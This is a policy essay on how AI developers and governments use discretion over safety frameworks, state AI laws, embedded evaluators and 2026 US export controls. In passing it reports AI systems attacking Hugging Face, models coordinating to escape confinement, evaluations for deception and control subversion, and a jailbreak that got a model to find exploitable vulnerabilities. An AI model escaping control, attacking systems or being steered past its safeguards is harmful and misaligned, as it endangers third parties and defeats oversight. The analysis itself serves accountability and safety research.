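Some delays would keep a poor test in use for another two months, and outsiders can make bad decisions too. But these drawbacks seem small for changes that reduce protection, which are the ones a developer has most reason to rush.

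Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its policy says the best way to apply its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. Meanwhile, the company plans to write another policy of its own, on the pace of development, by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

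### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The other two leading developers have also kept the power to amend their commitments. Google DeepMind described its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, as exploratory and expected it to change significantly. In the February 2025 version, it named internal councils that could review its response when a model came close to a threshold, but it set out no similar procedure for approving changes to the framework.

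OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a clearer procedure for changes. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and advises leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI also committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. One clause already allows OpenAI to relax its requirements in response to a competitor, so it may not need to amend the framework to do so.

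Neither company has made its framework meaningless merely by keeping this power, for the same reason that Anthropic has not. Anthropic's rules are the strictest of the three on paper, since they require a vote of the full board and consultation with a body outside management. People have criticised Anthropic's changes so closely partly because it publishes marked-up copies of most new versions.

### California's SB 53

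California was the first state to give developers' promises legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires such a developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In it, the developer must explain how it sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects model weights. The law does not limit how high a threshold may be or define when a developer must withhold a model. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its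 framework.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum. If a developer expected to lose more than $1 million by delaying a model, only bad publicity or the prospect of several penalties could deter it from a violation.

The developer may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The attorney general can punish a developer whose justification is missing or misleading, but not one whose justification is merely unconvincing. Suppose a framework forbids the release of a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the developer wants to release one. Releasing it under that framework would break the law, but if the developer first raises the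 threshold to permit the model, the release appears to be lawful as long as the developer publishes the change on time and describes it honestly.

SB 53 still improves on a purely voluntary policy, because a developer that secretly ignores its framework now takes a legal risk. Developers have had the power to amend their frameworks since the day the law took effect, so this power has not weakened the law over time. But the law's name could reassure people who assume that California sets the safety standard itself.

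Readers may also mistake Anthropic's best-known safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for the framework that California can enforce. Anthropic states in the policy that it handles requirements such as those of SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so changing the policy does not necessarily change the enforceable framework.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter original version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the developer's own policy permitted it. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

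Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did in early 2026. The final Act largely follows SB 53. It drops the ban and instead requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. Developers can change these frameworks under a similar rule, but must publish a justification. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

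New York added some protection by requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have violated it yet.

The RAISE Act is closer to the Swedish pattern than SB 53 is, because it kept its name while developers gained the power to set a standard that a court would otherwise have applied. But it is better described as a bill that its sponsors weakened to get it signed. Legislators replaced much of the text, and the stricter version never came into force, so no working protection was lost.

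### The first alleged breach

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

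OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. OpenAI had not amended its framework before the release, and its defence relied on its own interpretation of the existing text.

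## AI developers' power to judge their own compliance

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each dangerous ability, the table sets out a threshold, the harm a model could do beyond it and the safeguards OpenAI must then have. If a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity and OpenAI uses it on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI must guard against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The row makes no exception for models that cannot work independently for long periods.

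OpenAI's reading has some support in the text, because the neighbouring column on harms mentions long-range autonomy. But an appendix treats a lack of autonomy as one way of meeting the requirement and lists tests that could establish it. This more naturally suggests that OpenAI had to demonstrate the model's lack of autonomy and could not just decide that the requirement did not apply. A judge might disagree, but without a court case OpenAI's interpretation prevails, as it does at almost every other step of OpenAI's framework.

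### From a test to a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It addresses only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases existing risks of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development too.

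OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model and compares the scores with warning levels it chose beforehand. To avoid underestimating the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available supporting software. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can ask for slower studies first, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reads a second report on the planned safeguards and judges whether they are sufficient. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate.

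| Question | What the framework fixes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this model? | It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release | The advisory group, in doubtful cases |
| Which tests should OpenAI run, and which scores are a warning? | Tests should approximate the model's full abilities | OpenAI |
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Written definitions of High and Critical | The advisory group |
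| Are the safeguards adequate? | They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The advisory group |
| Should OpenAI release the model? | A High model needs adequate safeguards first | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Should outsiders test the model? | No fixed requirement | OpenAI |
| Has anyone violated the framework? | OpenAI must investigate reports from employees | OpenAI |

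Everyone in the right-hand column works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The advisory group has little independence from management, which appoints its members and chair for one-year terms. Management can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

The group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by applying "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, including test scores. Such judgment is hard to avoid in biology. A model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives "meaningful" help to a person with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. A test can measure how many laboratory questions the model answers correctly, but somebody has to judge how far those answers would get a novice. If a new model scored slightly above the warning level, the group could declare it High, ask for more research, or conclude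 that the test was flawed. An outsider who knew only the score could not tell which decision was right.

OpenAI made one threshold much more exact. A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. This leaves less to interpret, but OpenAI could confirm it only after research had been moving at that speed for months. The framework therefore gives an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but identifying one again requires judgement. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it would write that specification itself.

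There are good reasons to let a developer make these judgements. Its staff know the model best, they often have to decide quickly, and rigid tests go out of date, as Anthropic found with the first version of its policy. A developer can also use its discretion to be strict. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project's case against the company depends on that rating.

Even so, a reader cannot learn from the framework how safe a released model will be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, says the framework is not much of a commitment because it does not specify what level of assurance OpenAI has to reach. The commentary also points out that the framework contains very little about the tests, so anyone who wants to assess them has to consult the separate documents OpenAI publishes with its models.

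### If a rival takes less care

In announcing the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The framework allows this only if OpenAI:

- rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released such a system;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
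- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when the framework came out, but the provision has some logic. If anyone can use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, restricting an equally capable OpenAI model will stop few attackers and will still inconvenience honest users.

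OpenAI would judge both the danger of the rival's model and the effect of its own change, and nobody else would have to agree. It would make these judgments while under commercial pressure from a competitor with fewer restrictions. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had announced the change, but they could check how its safeguards compared with the rival's only as far as the information OpenAI shared allowed.

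The promise to remain more protective than the rival also sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 40, OpenAI could keep that promise by stopping 41. The condition about overall risk should rule out such a large drop, since some people who would misuse OpenAI's model would never have sought out the rival's, but OpenAI again assesses whether that condition is met.

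OpenAI may not need this provision to take a rival's behaviour into account. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". If a competitor's model has raised that baseline, the group could accept weaker safeguards without calling its decision an adjustment, so OpenAI would not have to publicly acknowledge one. An attentive reader might still notice, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may summarise or redact what it publishes.

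### Judging from published evidence

Outsiders have tried to establish how much these documents bind the companies. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) used a method called affordance analysis. An affordance is something an object or text makes possible for its users, as a handle lets them pull a door. The researchers took a list of dangers from the MIT AI Risk Repository and rated how strongly the framework pushes OpenAI to deal with each one, using a four-step scale on which a text can allow, encourage, request or demand an action.

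A study of OpenAI's safety framework found that it requests research and evaluation for only a small minority of AI risks and requires them for none. The framework requests systematic tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons or AI self-improvement. For nuclear and radiological weapons, and for models "going rogue", it requests research but not systematic tests. The study also found that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" abilities to cause severe harm and lets the chief executive override any safety recommendation.

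OpenAI could fairly reply that its framework covers few risks on purpose, because it deals only with the most severe harms and leaves the rest to other policies. The finding about "Medium" abilities uses a label that OpenAI removed from the April 2025 version, but OpenAI may still release any model below High without the special safeguards. The chief executive can overrule the advisory group, but the board can overrule the chief executive.

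The grades depend on the researchers' own reading. Under the framework, OpenAI "must" have adequate safeguards for High models, which many readers would call a demand. A reader who gives more weight to management's right to accept the remaining risk would grade the same text lower. Studying the text can also show only what OpenAI is free to do, not whether it has done so.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the 2023 White House pledges into a rubric and scored each company on its publicly known actions. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

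A company that takes a precaution and tells nobody looks the same from outside as one that does nothing, so the 83 per cent figure for OpenAI doesn't show what share of its promises it kept. Companies have good reasons to keep some precautions secret, especially those that protect model weights from theft. Apple signed a year after the first group, so it had less time to build a record. The pledges were often so vague that the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. Their main criticism was that the White House set up no way to monitor the companies or inform the public. More than two years after the first pledges, they still found it highly uncertain what the companies had done to fulfil them.

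### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

To find out whether a developer applies its rules honestly, an outsider needs the evidence behind its decisions. Anthropic has given METR some of this evidence. METR (2026) found in a May review that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to publish in a revised report. So outside criticism can lead a developer to argue its case better, even when the critic has no power over the developer's models.

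In its next report, from August, Anthropic argued at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. It based this argument on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment it did not know about was "very unlikely". It qualified some of the supporting claims with the word "somewhat". The report also included Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this was hardly an independent review.

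In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears, because limited ability protects people only until the models improve.

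Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report and could not inspect the company's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. Still, published reviews are a poor sample when companies can veto them, because a blocked review might never become known.

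Earlier in the year, METR worked on similar terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger that AI agents used inside these companies might start operating outside their developers' control. Any of the four could withdraw or redact non-public information. METR stated that, apart from the cases noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

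### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised, on Anthropic's behalf, to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access". These are outsiders who work inside a company and examine how it develops its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show the evidence to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions and reasoning.

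Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up the right to veto their reports but can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

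Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations, each with a fairly narrow task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a check on OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI's announcement describes the plans for METR and for Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

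| Assessor at OpenAI | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; some researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce (six weeks) | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts | One report; OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models must stay private |
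| METR (planned) | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Findings, under OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman's phrase does not fit these arrangements well. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive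 conversation. Under that rule, an employee with doubts about a model might well stay silent.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It and Transluce have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had let in credible outsiders without being forced to, but thought the company was retreating from Altman's promise. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the September 2026 White House accord and did not mention what Altman had said. The programme's assessors have been frank about its limits, so the public has less reason to believe that they see everything.

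### Redactions and delays

OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles OpenAI proposed in September for such work, including time to fix a problem before the assessor reveals it. Computer security researchers commonly allow time for repairs, with good reason, since an attacker could use an unrepaired flaw. A delay does more harm when the finding concerns a decision the company is about to make. If an assessor concludes that a model is unsafe to release but publishes after the release, the public learns of the warning too late to object.

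Redaction is harder to judge from outside. Under Apollo's agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it may remove confidential evidence behind the finding. Apollo may publish what it learned from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

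Anthropic provided the first large test of such terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, because details of how to accelerate AI research could make competition between developers more dangerous.

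METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a serious loss for outsiders, who can reasonably accept an expert's summary when evidence clearly points one way, but here would want to weigh the competing interpretations themselves.

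The right to mention redactions is still valuable. If a company removes embarrassing evidence, readers may now learn from a public note that something important is missing. They cannot tell from it whether the company had a good reason, but they know to be more careful with what remains.

### Whether outside assessors limit a developer's discretion

So far the assessors have mostly made a developer's discretion visible without reducing it. None of them can set a threshold, rule that a model has crossed one, or stop a release. Before its own pilot began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

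The disagreement about Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example. Anthropic's finding in August determined how the company treated its models, and METR could only disagree, even after seeing extensive non-public data. Anthropic's November filing came five days after METR published its review, but the company presumably knew METR's opinion earlier because it had the right to redact the review. METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic's models and expectations had also changed since July.

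*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic at all. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

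Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, which is the main difference between the two. The complaint about independence is less persuasive given METR's record so far, since METR repeatedly told Anthropic in this year's reviews that the company's arguments were inadequate. Personal ties could still affect smaller judgements, such as whether to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt when evidence is ambiguous, as METR says much of its evidence is.

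Access raises the same problem. Under Sweden's 1766 Act, anyone could ask for official records, and the Riksdag could overrule the Council when it refused. During its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends. However, OpenAI doesn't pay them, and Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

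Exposure can still change behaviour if being found out does enough harm. In the earlier example of the town council, felling the trees was worth 100. If discovery brought only embarrassment, equivalent to a loss of 50, the council would fell them even if it was certain to be caught. An AI developer could lose much more than that, because it may care a great deal about its reputation with customers, employees and governments. Published findings could also help a regulator, since an assessor's report might provide the evidence for a case under SB 53.

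At OpenAI, the assessor Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions there. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can also review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. If the directors use that power, the chief executive no longer makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. The public would still depend on directors whose deliberations it cannot see.

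State officials also have some influence over the board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that state attorneys general secured commitments from the company about its safety and security decisions. The group argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must therefore answer for how the company tested and supervised models that were coordinating to escape their confinement, and for how quickly it resumed training them.

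## Government discretion over AI rules and AI companies

Unlike outside assessors, a government can stop a developer from releasing a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI.

### The June order

In January 2025 Trump revoked a safety review that President Biden had made mandatory. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes his order of 2 June 2026 as close to that review in structure, but voluntary for developers.

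Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework". Under it, a developer could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which were powerful enough to qualify.

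Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump invoked no particular statute, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that without one he could not lawfully have set up mandatory licensing anyway. If so, he gave up very little power by including the clause. Developers also could not rely on the clause in court, because the order ends with a standard provision that it creates no enforceable rights.

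The essay also points out that the 30 days run until a model goes to trusted partners, which can happen without a public release. The order does not define trusted partners or limit how long they may have a model to themselves, so a developer and the government could keep a model restricted to them indefinitely.

### The export-control letter

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

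After learning of this, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

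Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

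The department used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But according to Lawfare, a website on national security law, nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The legal grounds were open to challenge. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review argues that neither the statute nor the regulations make access to a model an export.

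Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referring to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. The German broadcaster DW reports that his letter also mentioned commitments by Anthropic, including a promise to detect and address security risks proactively.

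Anthropic disputed how serious the original problem was. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. It still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

### Licensing in practice

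The government delayed OpenAI's next model without a letter. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this, and it cited no legal order. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news". *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

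Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that this was licensing in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He also sees the action against Anthropic as an implied threat that keeps other developers from treating the government's requests as optional.

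Conner repeated the description in an October article for Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several points the government had left unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar conclusion by late June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the supposedly voluntary programme an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval.

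The evidence that OpenAI acted under threat is circumstantial. The company may have shared the government's concerns or wanted good relations with a major customer. Still, its announcement came two weeks after the government shut down a rival's best models, and any sensible company would have taken that into account.

The government says publicly that it does not license models. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The government can also argue that the export controls addressed a specific security risk and ended once officials considered it resolved. This describes the formal steps fairly, but it does not explain what a developer must do to avoid the next letter.

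### Secret rules

Developers and the public cannot find the answer in the framework, because the government has kept it secret. Officials finalised it around 1 August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the names of its participants and the legal authority behind it. The group received nothing and sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

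Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page in its reply of 30 October. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records identify trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a model. Officials cited a draft executive order from May as the legal authority, but they withheld that too. Their grounds for withholding the records included national security, business confidentiality, and the privacy of legal advice and internal deliberations.

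Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer could use a published test of hacking ability to train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could use a list of trusted partners to choose targets. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could publish the abilities that trigger a review while keeping the detailed tests classified. Officials would also find it hard to justify withholding a programme's legal basis on the ground that an attacker might use it.

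Sweden's Council of the Realm had real secrets too, but it granted most requests for its records under the 1766 Act, and the Riksdag could overrule its refusals. In the American case, a court can review the refusal, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on it as of early November.

### The comparison with the 1774 Act

Under both the 1774 Act and the June order, the government could punish a publisher or withdraw a product after release, and the rules were hard to predict. The Act did not restore general prior censorship and the order did not introduce licensing, so neither a Swedish printer nor Anthropic had anyone to ask for approval beforehand. Anthropic had no licence to apply for on 9 June, but learned three days later that it needed one.

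The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, names three basic elements of the rule of law: people can know the rules, they can adapt to them in advance, and officials act only where they have clear authority. The American measures do badly on the first two, because the government kept the framework secret and imposed the licence requirement after the models were on sale. Whether officials had clear authority remains disputed.

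However, the disclaimer in the June order only partly fits the four-part test for hollowing out, because it was weakly drafted from the start. It has kept its full text, and the White House still uses the voluntary label to reassure people. But the clause limits only what that part of the order authorises. It never restricted export controls, so the Commerce Department did not have to reinterpret it before acting against Anthropic. The president could also withdraw the whole order at any time.

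The older advisory opinions are a closer match. For years, software companies had taken them as assurance that remote access was not an export. The department left them unchanged while acting on the opposite view, deciding for itself whether its earlier position still applied. However, it acted on that view for less than three weeks and against one company. If it treats remote access as an export when that suits it and follows the opinions otherwise, outcomes will no longer depend on the text of the opinions.

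A more basic difference is that the pledges and safety frameworks are meant to protect the public from developers, while the disclaimer, like the 1766 Act, is meant to protect private parties from the state. Weakening the disclaimer could therefore make the public either safer or less safe.

Government discretion can arguably make AI safer. Early access lets government experts test a model before criminals can use it, and delaying its release gives defenders time to repair their software. A developer that fears a shutdown also has a strong reason to fix its safeguards, and Anthropic did improve its filter within weeks. Conner himself thinks that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that the government may sometimes need the power to restrict a dangerous model.

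But officials can use the same power for purposes that have nothing to do with safety. Conner imagines the government secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He also worries that a president could block one company's model and approve a model from a competitor his family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but secret rules would make it difficult to find out.

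The shutdown also directly harmed security, because people who were using Mythos to defend computer systems lost access to it for two weeks. It may have made developers wary of outside researchers too, since a report of a fairly minor flaw had taken Anthropic's best products offline. If companies respond by discouraging such reports, they will take longer to learn about serious flaws.

Some lawyers would extend the protections of press law to AI. In the 1990s, the digital rights group EFF challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the US Constitution protects computer code as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether a model's weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include the same protections even if they are not. Officials could still impose some restrictions,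 but they would have to justify each one before an independent judge.

Anthropic and Conner want similar remedies, although Anthropic has to work with the government and Conner is one of its critics. Anthropic calls for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers and for a "durable, transparent process". Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Officials would still use judgement under such a law, but a developer could learn the rules in advance and argue that officials had broken them.

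### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

Anthropic had already been in a dispute with the government before the one over Fable. Earlier in 2026, the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, this effectively barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology.

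The government made two such designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one of them unconstitutional because it was retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

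The forecasts from March are a reason for caution in predicting the final result. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes legal commentary claiming that the designation would not survive its first legal challenge.

The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a supplier could change a model or switch it off during a combat operation that relies on it. But the Pentagon could address that by buying from another supplier, and refusing to buy is much milder than a designation that also affects what contractors may use.

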